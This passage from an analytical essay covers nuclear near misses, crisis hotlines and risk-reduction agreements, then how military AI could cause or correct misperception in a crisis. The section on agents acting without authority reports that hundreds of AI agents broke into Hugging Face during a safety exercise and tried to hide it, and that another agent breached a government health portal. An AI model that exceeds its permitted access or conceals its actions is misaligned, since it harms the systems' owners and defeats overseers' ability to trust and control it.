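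A crisis can contain several such chains. If five independent incidents each carried a 1.4 percent chance of a launch, the chance of at least one launch would be about 7 percent. This is one reason to think the Cuban crisis was more dangerous than Able Archer, even if no single incident in it came very close to a launch.

Engineers use this kind of reasoning for accidents that have not happened yet. Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, gives the example of Concorde, which had no fatal crash until July 2000, when a tyre burst, the pieces ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft came down. Before then, Concorde's tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of its tyre failures had pierced a tank. Anyone who had studied these first two steps could have seen the danger before the crash.

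Hellman applies the method to B-59. If the reports about the submarine are right, he thinks around 25 percent "would not be unreasonable" as the chance that the nuclear torpedo would be used, since one of the two officers wanted to fire it. The estimate depends heavily on those reports, and the witnesses disagree about whether the captain gave any such order. Counting officers is also a weak basis for a number. In discussing a 1999 dispute in Kosovo, where a British general refused an American general's order that risked a clash with Russian troops, Hellman treats one officer out of two as 50 percent. B-59 is also a single event, unlike the many burst tyres that Concorde's engineers could count.

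He also uses Kennedy's remark that the odds of war in 1962 were between one in three and even. As Jervis noted, Kennedy probably meant fighting of any kind. A single nuclear torpedo would have made a general nuclear war much more likely, but would not necessarily have started one. Some disagreements about near misses arise because people use the same term for different things when they estimate the risk.

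Hellman's overall estimate is that nuclear deterrence has about a 1 percent chance of failing each year. He argues that even a crude figure is useful, because a risk of one in 100 million a year would be tolerable and 1 percent would not. At 1 percent, a child with 85 years to live has a 57 percent chance of seeing a nuclear war. The absence of nuclear war so far is only weak evidence about whether the estimate is right. If the risk had been 1 percent in each of the 66 years he counts from 1955, the chance of avoiding nuclear war would have been about 51 percent. With a risk of 0.1 percent, it would have been 94 percent. Survival therefore favours the lower figure by less than two to one, and someone who began with a strong belief in either would have little reason to drop it.

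*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes 14 routes to nuclear war and collects 60 historical incidents. It assigns no probabilities, because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to war and any figure would need "considerable guesswork". It too uses B-59 as an example of the disagreement. Declining to give a number is more honest for any single incident. But governments must decide how much to spend on reducing the risk, and a government that refuses to estimate the risk will in practice act on an estimate it has not examined.

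### Luck and control

The dispute over near misses is partly about why they did not lead to war. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known defender of nuclear deterrence, thought that leaders understand what a nuclear war would do to them and that this makes such a war extremely unlikely. Sagan answered that leaders do not control everything that happens below them, so accidents, false alarms and inadvertent escalation could start a war that no leader wanted. The Vandenberg missile test and the training tape of October 1962 are the kind of evidence he used.

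Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) argue in *Too Close for Comfort* that many incidents came quite close to nuclear use, and that individuals sometimes prevented it by departing from protocol. Bruno Tertrais (2017) reviewed the record in *"On The Brink"—Really?* and concluded that nothing since the Second World War had come close. They often interpret the same events differently. On the first view, Stanislav Petrov was a stroke of luck, because another officer might have believed the satellites, while on the second he was a safeguard that worked, since the Soviet Union put trained officers in his bunker to judge whether an alarm was real.

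A fair way to separate luck from control is to ask whether the outcome would probably have been the same with a different person in the post or slightly different weather. Petrov's alarm would probably have ended the same way with a more credulous officer on duty, because the General Staff could still have checked for other signs and the procedure was normally to wait for explosions. Charles Maultsby's flight might well have ended differently, because he got home largely by chance and Kennedy heard about it too late for good judgement in Washington to matter. The shooting down of Rudolf Anderson falls in between, because Khrushchev had lost control of his air defences but Kennedy kept control of the American response.

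The number of incidents supports the sceptics more than is usually recognised, because none after 1945 ended in nuclear use. If each of 60 independent incidents had carried a 10 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance that all of them would end without it would have been about 0.2 percent. With a 1 percent chance each, it would have been about 55 percent. Most of the famous near misses were therefore probably not very close to nuclear use, although a few could have been extremely dangerous. This inference is subject to survivorship bias, because if one incident had led to a large enough war, there might be nobody left to study the record.

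Bennett expects the published cases to set a lower limit on the danger, because governments have strong reasons to hide their close calls. The list is incomplete, as he says, but he also notes that the people involved occasionally exaggerate. Exaggerated cases, of which Able Archer may be one, bias the estimate of the danger upward.

Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote *Too Close for Comfort*, thinks the belief that nuclear crises can be controlled is itself dangerous. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* he argues that this overconfidence comes from a failure to learn from past crises, and that some of its sources are particularly acute in France. The danger is plausible, since a leader who thinks crises are controllable has less reason to avoid one. Procedures still matter, even though luck played a part. Sagan's cases are most useful for finding particular faults that governments can repair,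 such as a missile test that nobody thought to cancel.

The two views also lead to different policies. Keeping missiles ready to launch at short notice may deter an attack, but it leaves less time to discover that an alarm is false. Those who trust the safeguards worry more about weakening deterrence, while those who credit luck worry more about false alarms. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* says that "we don't really know why we have never had a thermonuclear war", and historians cannot settle the disagreement by studying the peaceful outcome alone.

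### The hotline

In October 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes waited many hours for each other's messages. Simon and Simon (2017) report in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* that Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, had suggested to American officials in 1958 that the two governments set up a direct link, and that Washington formally proposed one in April 1962. The talks then stalled, but the crisis gave both governments a reason to finish them.

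The American paper that restarted the talks in December 1962 was explicitly about misperception. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, summarises its warnings that a government may see provocation where none was intended, or mistake an accident or unauthorised act for a deliberate one. The two sides signed an agreement on 20 June 1963, and the hotline, which carried typed messages, opened on 30 August. The negotiators had rejected a telephone because a leader might lose his temper or phrase something badly, or an interpreter might mistranslate. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement a first step towards reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation".

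A hotline is best suited to mistakes about current actions. If an aircraft strays over a border, the government that sent it knows the truth and wants the other side to know it quickly. If the line had existed in October 1962, Kennedy could have used it to explain Maultsby's flight once he learned of it. The line is much less useful against mistakes about intentions. A government that planned to attack would send the same reassurances as one that did not, so the message should hardly change the recipient's estimate of the risk of attack. The hotline was available throughout Able Archer, but it could have helped only if Moscow had asked a question or Washington had realised that Moscow had one.

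The best evidence on how the hotline worked comes from the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. This was the first of eleven known times the superpowers used it during the Cold War, and the only one for which scholars have ready access to the messages. In May, Moscow had helped start the crisis by giving Egypt a false report that Israeli troops were massing on the Syrian border. Neither side used the hotline for the next three weeks. Once war broke out on 5 June, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 19 messages in six days.

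Johnson opened only one of these exchanges, on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. He told Moscow that the aircraft he was sending towards the ship were going to investigate. This was close to what the hotline's designers intended. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting within hours, and warned of a clash that could lead to "a grave catastrophe". In response, Johnson moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at this moment. Henry Kissinger later described sending a message over it in 1971 to keep up the pressure on Moscow.

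Johnson told Kosygin that their exchanges had helped, but he said so to his face at a summit two weeks later, when he had reason to be polite. Simon and Simon call the hotline a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, partly because its messages moved faster than the ordinary diplomacy that might have told each leader what was happening. Johnson's assurances that Israel had stopped fighting in Syria, for instance, did not match what Kosygin was hearing, and a mismatch like that can make a badly informed leader look like a liar.

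There is some evidence that the hotline corrected misperceptions, but it is weak. The *Liberty* message probably removed one cause for alarm, but nobody can show that Moscow would otherwise have misread the aircraft, let alone that war would have followed.

### Agreements on incidents and notifications

Later agreements were meant to stop misunderstandings before they reached a head of government. On 30 September 1971 the two sides agreed to add satellite circuits to the hotline and signed an accidents agreement, which called for them to use the line to give notice of activities the other might misunderstand, such as missile launches. In 1972 they signed an agreement on incidents at sea, which required ships and aircraft to keep a safe distance, barred them from simulating attacks on one another, and set up regular meetings for naval officers to review complaints.

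In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching any long-range land-based or submarine-launched ballistic missile. This would have covered the Atlas test at Vandenberg in 1962. A 1989 agreement required each side to give at least fourteen days' notice of one large strategic exercise involving heavy bombers each year.

Notification measures change how observers interpret a warning indicator. Without notice, a missile launch is a rare event that may signal an attack. If a state announces the date and place of a launch, observers expect it and learn very little from seeing it, while an unannounced launch becomes more informative. A state could still try to hide an attack behind an announced test, but the attack would have to match the announcement.

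Advance notice would have helped less with Able Archer. European states had agreed in 1975 to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops, which covered the big field exercises of the autumn but not a headquarters rehearsal with few soldiers moving. The 1989 agreement concerned bombers, so it would not have covered the rehearsal either. In any case, the Warsaw Pact already knew the exercise was coming and had much of its script. If some Soviet officers were afraid, it was because they doubted what the exercise was for, and an announcement could not have resolved that doubt.

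Good evidence that the agreements prevented anything is hard to find. Ifri's *Strategic risk reduction between nuclear weapons possessors* argues that such measures have brought concrete benefits by guiding behaviour in tense periods and reducing ambiguity. That seems likely for encounters at sea, where the rules addressed specific and frequent manoeuvres. The claim is hard to test for nuclear war, as with the near misses themselves, because success means that no war happened. Ifri also warns that badly designed measures could raise the risk of war.

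In the spring of 1983, Washington proposed adding a facsimile link to the hotline so that leaders could send each other maps and charts. The two governments agreed to it in July 1984, eight months after Able Archer, and the link was in place by 1986. Because the proposal came before the exercise, the agreement can't be read simply as a lesson of the war scare.

### Did the scare change Reagan's policy?

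In a televised speech on 16 January 1984, Reagan called for dialogue with Moscow in a much softer tone than he had used in his "evil empire" speech the previous March. The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* that American policy turned at this point, more than a year before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and that the frights of autumn 1983 were an important cause. Torigian likewise reads Reagan's diaries as evidence that his belief in a Soviet war scare helped lead him to seek a steadier relationship.

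The diary shows that Reagan was thinking about Soviet fear within a week of the exercise, but not that the exercise was the reason. That autumn he had also dealt with the Korean airliner and watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas that he said depressed him. The British did not discuss how to raise the Soviet reaction with Washington until the following spring, after the speech. Matlock's January assessment and McFarlane's later recollection also suggest that the White House was sceptical of the scare.

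In *Engaging the Evil Empire*, Miles instead finds that Reagan and Andropov both already wanted better relations, and that contacts behind the scenes continued through the worst of 1983. On this account, Reagan's speech in January 1984 changed the tone of his policy more than its direction. The speech fits that reading fairly well, since he presented America's recovered strength as the reason it could now negotiate. General alarm about nuclear war probably made him more willing to reassure Moscow, but the case that Able Archer caused the change is weak.

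Of all the changes, this one came closest to addressing the misperception of 1983, because it concerned how Moscow saw American intentions. There is little sign that it worked quickly. The Soviet-bloc intelligence services kept adding indicators to RYaN's list until 1986 and did not close the programme until 1991. Relations improved greatly in between, but Gorbachev was in power by then, and his influence is hard to separate from that of Reagan's reassurances.

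If Reagan did overestimate how frightened the Soviets had been, the mistake may have done some good. Torigian compares it with two mistakes from which leaders drew the opposite lesson. Richard Nixon wrongly believed that nuclear threats had ended the Korean War, and Khrushchev wrongly believed that his own threats had settled the Suez crisis of 1956, six years before he sent missiles to Cuba.

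## Present uses of AI and the routes to misperception

In 1962 CIA analysts read the refugees' reports, counted the ships and measured the launching rails in the photographs. Software now does part of this work, and armed forces have begun to consult language models when planning operations. In a crisis these tools could give leaders false beliefs or correct those they already hold.

### What AI does now

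Since 2017 the US military has used image-recognition software, under Project Maven, to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone video. In 2025 NATO bought a later version for its operational headquarters. Such software is a decision-support system, which sorts information or proposes options for a human to decide on.

Language models came later. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reports that the US military used Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, during the January 2026 raid against Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela, but does not explain what Claude did. The raid led to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. xAI has agreed to let the military use its model Grok in classified systems. Kenneth Payne of King's College London told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that strategists already use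 models for advice.

Tools for more senior officials were still under development in July 2025, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025). The paper gives the hypothetical example of a staff officer who gives a model data on recent Russian troop movements and asks how the United States could deter Moscow. Any answer would have to rest on some assumption about why the troops had moved, so the officer could end up with the model's interpretation of Russian intentions without having asked for it.

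Governments have published much less about AI in nuclear warning and command. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help his command make decisions but must never make them itself. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a UN General Assembly resolution on nuclear command systems, describes the military use of AI in general as already happening and AI-driven decisions in nuclear command as a possibility. Some other uses are only planned. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to expand the use of AI and drones.

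AI could still affect a nuclear crisis from outside the nuclear command system. Neither the analysts who wrote the September 1962 estimate on Cuba nor the KGB officers who collected indicators for RYaN had any part in launching nuclear weapons.

### Warnings learned from rare events

Developers train machine-learning systems on past examples, but there are none of a nuclear surprise attack. Developers would have to use simulations or similar real events, such as conventional invasions. They would probably also include far more attacks than history justifies, because a system trained on almost none can score well by never raising an alarm.

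This can make the system badly overconfident. Suppose half of the training examples are attacks, and the system later reports a 90 percent chance of attack. That figure means the signs are nine times as likely before an attack as at other times. If the real base rate is 1 in 10,000 per week, the chance of attack is about 0.09 percent, or one in 1,100. An official who believed the 90 percent figure would overestimate the danger a thousandfold, even though the software was working as trained.

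Developers can correct for this if they know the real base rate, but for nuclear attack they would be guessing. A long record without false alarms would not help much either. After 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, without one, a statistician could say with 95 percent confidence only that the system's false-alarm rate was below about 0.3 percent a week. If the rate were 0.3 percent and the system caught 90 percent of real attacks, about 97 percent of its alarms would be false, given the same base rate.

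The problem is smaller for systems that detect missiles in flight. Countries launch hundreds of rockets a year, so developers have plenty of real rocket flames on which to train software, and training it on reflected sunlight as well might have prevented the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov faced. The problem is much greater for software that, like RYaN, must infer from scattered signs whether a government has decided to attack. Elbaum and Panter add that language models invent facts, omit information and cannot detect when important context is missing.

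### One error in several systems

Officers dismissed several Cold War alarms because a second, separate system showed nothing. AI would weaken that check if systems that looked separate shared a model, training data or a source of information. Only a few companies make the strongest language models, so two agencies, or two allied governments, could easily ask the same model the same question.

Suppose three warning systems each give a false warning in 5 percent of ordinary weeks. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together about once in 8,000 weeks. If a shared flaw causes false warnings in all three in 4 percent of weeks, they will be wrong together about once in 25 weeks. An official who saw three matching warnings could not tell from the warnings alone which case applied.

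Language models can also make a single report look like several. An analyst might ask a model to summarise a rumour and file the summary in a database, where a colleague's model might find it and cite it as a second source. KGB posts could repeat one another's rumours in much the same way, but a model also rewords them, which makes the copies harder to recognise.

Governments could reduce this risk by buying from several companies and by keeping at least one physical sensor outside the shared software. They could also use AI to trace claims to their origin across thousands of documents, which no team of analysts could do in a crisis. Buying from several companies is probably the weakest of these precautions, because the companies train their models on much of the same public text, and the models may reproduce the same conventional wisdom about an adversary.

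### Less time to decide

*Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum in New York in December 2026 warned that AI in defence systems could leave decision-makers less time to weigh their options and defuse a crisis. The UN General Assembly had raised the same concern a year earlier, particularly about the decision to launch.

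Used well, AI could give leaders more time to decide, because it can speed up the assessment of an alarm and does not make missiles fly faster. If satellites give 30 minutes' warning and officers need 10 minutes to assess an alarm, software that took 2 minutes would give leaders another 8. The danger comes from what each side expects of the other. A government that thinks its adversary can plan and begin an attack within an hour may feel that it has to be able to respond just as quickly. It might then use the minutes it has saved to act sooner, or authorize its officers in advance to respond.

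Kennedy had six days to deliberate in secret, and Zegart thinks he would have ordered an air strike if he had decided on the first day. A planning tool that produced a complete strike plan that morning would have removed one practical reason to wait. Elbaum and Panter, who favour military use of language models, accept that leaders in a crisis often need to slow things down.

But the time available is partly a political choice. A government that expects enough of its weapons to survive an attack, as the Soviet Union did in Podvig's account, does not have to act on a fast machine's output.

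### Forged recordings and documents

Forgeries have appeared in several recent conflicts but have so far had little effect on leaders. In March 2022 hackers used a Ukrainian television station's website to post a video in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to surrender. The forgery was poor, Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier of such a video, and Zelensky answered with a real one the same day. In May 2023 a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved American share prices. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, some Indian news outlets ran a forged video in which a Pakistani military spokesman admitted losing two aircraft.

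A cruder deception in 2008 had a greater effect. During the terrorist attack on Mumbai that November, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, with war. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* reported that Pakistan put its air force on high alert for about a day. The caller needed no AI, because he reached the president directly at a time when the threat was believable. Software that copies a person's voice would make such a call more convincing. Officials can protect themselves by calling back on a number they already have, but they have to remember to do it under pressure. The Moscow–Washington hotline has some protection because it carries text rather than speech.

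Forgers may also target machines. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes experts' fears that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decision-making systems and lead to hasty launch decisions. Many small false reports might be enough to change what the software puts at the top of an analyst's list, so a forger would not need one perfect video to fool a head of government.

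Forgery also makes it easier to deny real evidence. On 25 October 1962 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, showed the Security Council photographs of the missile sites. Eighteen months earlier he had presented a photograph of a supposed Cuban defector's bomber, not knowing that the CIA had painted the plane in Cuban colours. Today Moscow could claim that such photographs were made with AI, and many people would find that plausible. The claim would hurt Washington's case with the public and other governments more than with Khrushchev, who knew what he had sent to Cuba.

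### Autonomous weapons and AI-planned exercises

Officials tend to see an adversary's acts as more deliberate than they are, as ExComm did when a Soviet battery shot down Rudolf Anderson. An autonomous aircraft or ship could provoke the same mistake by crossing a border or manoeuvring aggressively. The other side would try to work out who had ordered the move and why, though there might have been no order or reason. The government that owned the machine might also be unable to explain its behaviour quickly.

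An exercise designed with AI might be harder to interpret than Able Archer was. East German officials could reassure themselves in 1983 partly because the autumn manoeuvres looked like those of earlier years. If planners asked a model for a surprising new scenario every year, the other side could no longer make that comparison. Its own software might add to the alarm if it flagged departures from the usual pattern.

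This argument rests on analogy rather than any known case. Planners could also ask a model to review a draft exercise plan and flag anything that might look to Moscow or Beijing like preparation for a real attack.

One incident suggests that removing people from aircraft can make a clash less dangerous. When Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that it might kill 150 people and would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In the Cuban crisis, Kennedy had to consider the death of a pilot. The drone was under remote control, so the incident is weak evidence about machines that choose their own course. Commanders may also send drones where they would not send pilots, which could make incidents less serious but more frequent.

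### AI agents acting without authority

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by itself, for example by running programs and using websites. In 2026 agents broke into outside systems. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

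VOA does not report that any government mistook either incident for an attack by another state, and Australia publicly blamed an AI agent. But neither incident was a hard test of whether governments would make that mistake, because Hugging Face is a company and Australia is an American ally with little reason to suspect Washington of attacking its health service.

A similar breach of a Chinese government site during a confrontation over Taiwan would be much harder to judge. Investigators might find that an American company's software had broken in and tried to cover its tracks, which is roughly what they would expect of American spies. Washington could deny responsibility and blame a runaway AI agent, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. The company's records would be better evidence, if Beijing could see them in time and believed they were genuine.

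Criminals and foreign intelligence services often break into government computers, and governments rarely treat this as an act of war, so another intrusion would be unlikely to start a nuclear crisis unless it reached a system connected with nuclear weapons. If an AI agent damaged a missile-warning network when both sides were already on alert, the damage could look like an attempt to keep the country from detecting a strike, like the bombed radar in Posen's argument.

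### How AI could correct mistakes

Several errors in 1962 were failures to notice things that were physically there. The Americans missed the cargo ships riding high in the water, about nine-tenths of the Soviet troops, and perhaps early construction at Guanajay. Frequent satellite pictures, with software to compare them, might have found some of this. Satellites would also have avoided the risk of losing another U-2, which worried Dean Rusk. AI is likely to help most with mistakes like these, about what the other side has and is doing.

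AI could also help analysts sort large numbers of reports. John McCone found that only eight of some 3,500 reports of missiles in Cuba were valid. If software had put six of those eight among its top 100, about one in 17 reports on that list would have been valid, compared with one in 440 overall. But developers would have needed examples to train the software on, and the 200 or so reports from before January 1962 were false. A program trained on those might have learned to rank later valid reports at the bottom.

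A less obvious use of AI is to help a government keep track of its own forces. Software that compared test and flight schedules with the state of alert could have flagged the Atlas test at Vandenberg and Charles Maultsby's flight in advance, without any need to infer Soviet intentions.

However, sensors good enough to find hidden missiles could also find the mobile launchers and submarines that let a government wait out an alarm. In Schelling's terms, this would lower the threshold at which striking first made sense. Each government might then understand the other's forces better but have more reason to fear them.

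AI might also expose analysts' assumptions. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay argues that language models are useful for exploring how a crisis might develop, not for predicting how it will. He gives a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and asks it to weigh escalation against restraint. He repeats the simulation hundreds of times under different conditions. Because nuclear strategists have only a handful of real crises to learn from, he thinks refusing such help would also be risky.

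Sherman Kent's analysts could have used a method like this to test their assumption that Khrushchev understood how Americans felt about Castro. If they had run some simulations in which he understood this and others in which he didn't, they might have seen how heavily their conclusion depended on that assumption.

But the hundreds of simulations all come from one model and one body of material, so they are weaker evidence than hundreds of separate crises would be. Keay also says that exercises with human players confirmed the model's results about when states first use nuclear weapons. He had already given the model lessons from such exercises, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems. A model trained mostly on Western writing might also repeat the mirror-imaging of Kent's staff. The simulations are still a useful check on assumptions whenever they raise a question that analysts can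 investigate by other means.

AI can help expose forgeries too. Software can search for the original of an altered photograph or match the background of a video to satellite images. Governments can also attach digital signatures to their own recordings, so that others can check whether anyone has changed them. Programs that only judge whether a recording looks fake are less reliable, because most recordings are genuine. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of forgeries and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine recordings. If one recording in 100 is forged, only about 16 percent of the recordings it flags will be forgeries, so careless use of the detector would discredit a good deal of genuine evidence.

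### Promises of human control

On 16 November 2024 the United States and China affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A president who ordered a launch after reading a false warning from a machine would still have kept that promise. France and Britain have made a broader promise, which covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" is important because misperception usually begins with the information.

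India, which also has nuclear weapons, told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use them, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

The UN General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025 with a resolution that demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies to that effect. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed countries voted against it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that no nuclear-weapon state supported the resolution, which means China abstained.

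The United States, Britain and France thus opposed a text whose main principle they had already accepted in some form. Their opposition suggests that they will not readily let other countries define what human control requires. It is only weak evidence that they want machines to launch nuclear weapons, because they may have objected to the text's scope or to its repeated calls for eliminating nuclear weapons.

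A more general resolution had met less resistance the year before. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records a committee vote of 165 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against, on a text that listed miscalculation and escalation among the possible risks of military AI. The resolution mainly asked governments to cooperate voluntarily and send in their views.

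The 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons repeated the call for human control on 4 December 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the meeting.

These promises are still worth having because they rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but they do much less to prevent misperception. Every dangerous order in October 1962 came from a person, often a badly informed one. People also tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias), so having a human make the final decision may add less protection than the promises imply.

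### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the two governments also set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The American government calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.

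Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said before the summit that the two sides were discussing agents that escape control and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

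Specialists told VOA how the channel might be used. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought that an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely reason to use it. Both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents, and then agree on how serious one must be before they tell the other side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

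The threshold for sending a notice is difficult to set. If it is low, officials will receive so many notices that they may miss an important one. If it is high, a small intrusion into a sensitive network may go unexplained until the other side has drawn its own conclusion. Like the hotline, the channel could carry a quick explanation of an accident but could not prove that it was true. If each side regularly reported small incidents in calm periods, with technical evidence that the other could check, a later explanation would be more believable.

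In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. He still described the alert channel as something they had agreed to establish.

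Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Such an agreement would cover much more than the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons, but "involved" could mean anything from long deliberation to approving a machine's plan with one click. In a vaguer account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Until the two governments publish a common text, Bessent's account is better evidence of what the US wants than of what China has accepted.

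In its summary of the meeting, the Chinese government promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks in a joint declaration in Shenzhen, but gave no timetable. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) quotes Putin admitting that the declaration did not set ambitious goals.

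## Experiments with people using machine advice

Governments that promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons are relying on people to notice when a machine is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, can lead an officer to act on a false alarm or to miss a real danger because the machine gave no alarm. People can also make the opposite error, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice despite good reason to think it more reliable than their own judgement.

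Both errors have contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot missile's automated identification system failed, its crews relied on it by habit, and three people died. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, illustrate the reverse error with the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 although, by their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian.

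Experiments on these errors are easy to misread because misperception and escalation are different things. A leader can escalate with an accurate view of the enemy, or misread the enemy completely and do nothing. A study measures misperception by comparing what people believe with the truth, and escalation by recording how violent a course they choose.

### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

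Horowitz and Kahn tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

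Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted that people who knew a little about AI would rely on it most, and their estimates fit this prediction. The chance of changing an answer on the AI's advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most.

That curve is shallow, and its far end is based on few people. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a background scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. A larger problem is that the researchers counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they measured reliance rather than error. In the practice rounds, people averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing.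 People who do barely better than chance have good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser, so much of this reliance may have been sensible.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring error. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

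This study measures a narrow kind of misperception. Each picture had a correct answer, and participants who switched away from that answer ended up with a false belief. The Soviet controllers who took the Korean airliner for a spy plane made roughly this kind of mistake. But no participant had to decide whether to shoot, so the study doesn't measure escalation. A wing shape is also much easier to check than a government's intentions.

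The researchers think that West Point's training explains the cadets' better results, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77 percent of their practice answers right against 52 percent for the civilians. They had also chosen a military career, and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey. The civilians had taken part three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools.

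The paper also reports that distrust was far more common than automation bias, counting 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the civilians' as rejections of correct AI advice. These figures are probably much too high. The researchers write that they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals suggest that they kept all the easy trials with AI advice. The cadets completed 2,360 trials, half of them easy, and received AI advice in 44 percent, which gives about 519 easy trials with advice. The paper analyses 516.

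If so, a cadet who answered correctly, learned that the AI agreed and kept the same answer would count as rejecting its advice. If the cadets were right first time as often as they were in practice, about 200 of their 229 supposed rejections would be cases like this. The result for automation bias is more reliable, because switching from a right answer to a wrong one is always a mistake.

### When people trust too much or too little

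Reliable machines seem to encourage automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Officers might therefore be least likely to question a warning system that had gone twenty years without a false alarm. The system Stanislav Petrov had to judge was only about a year old.

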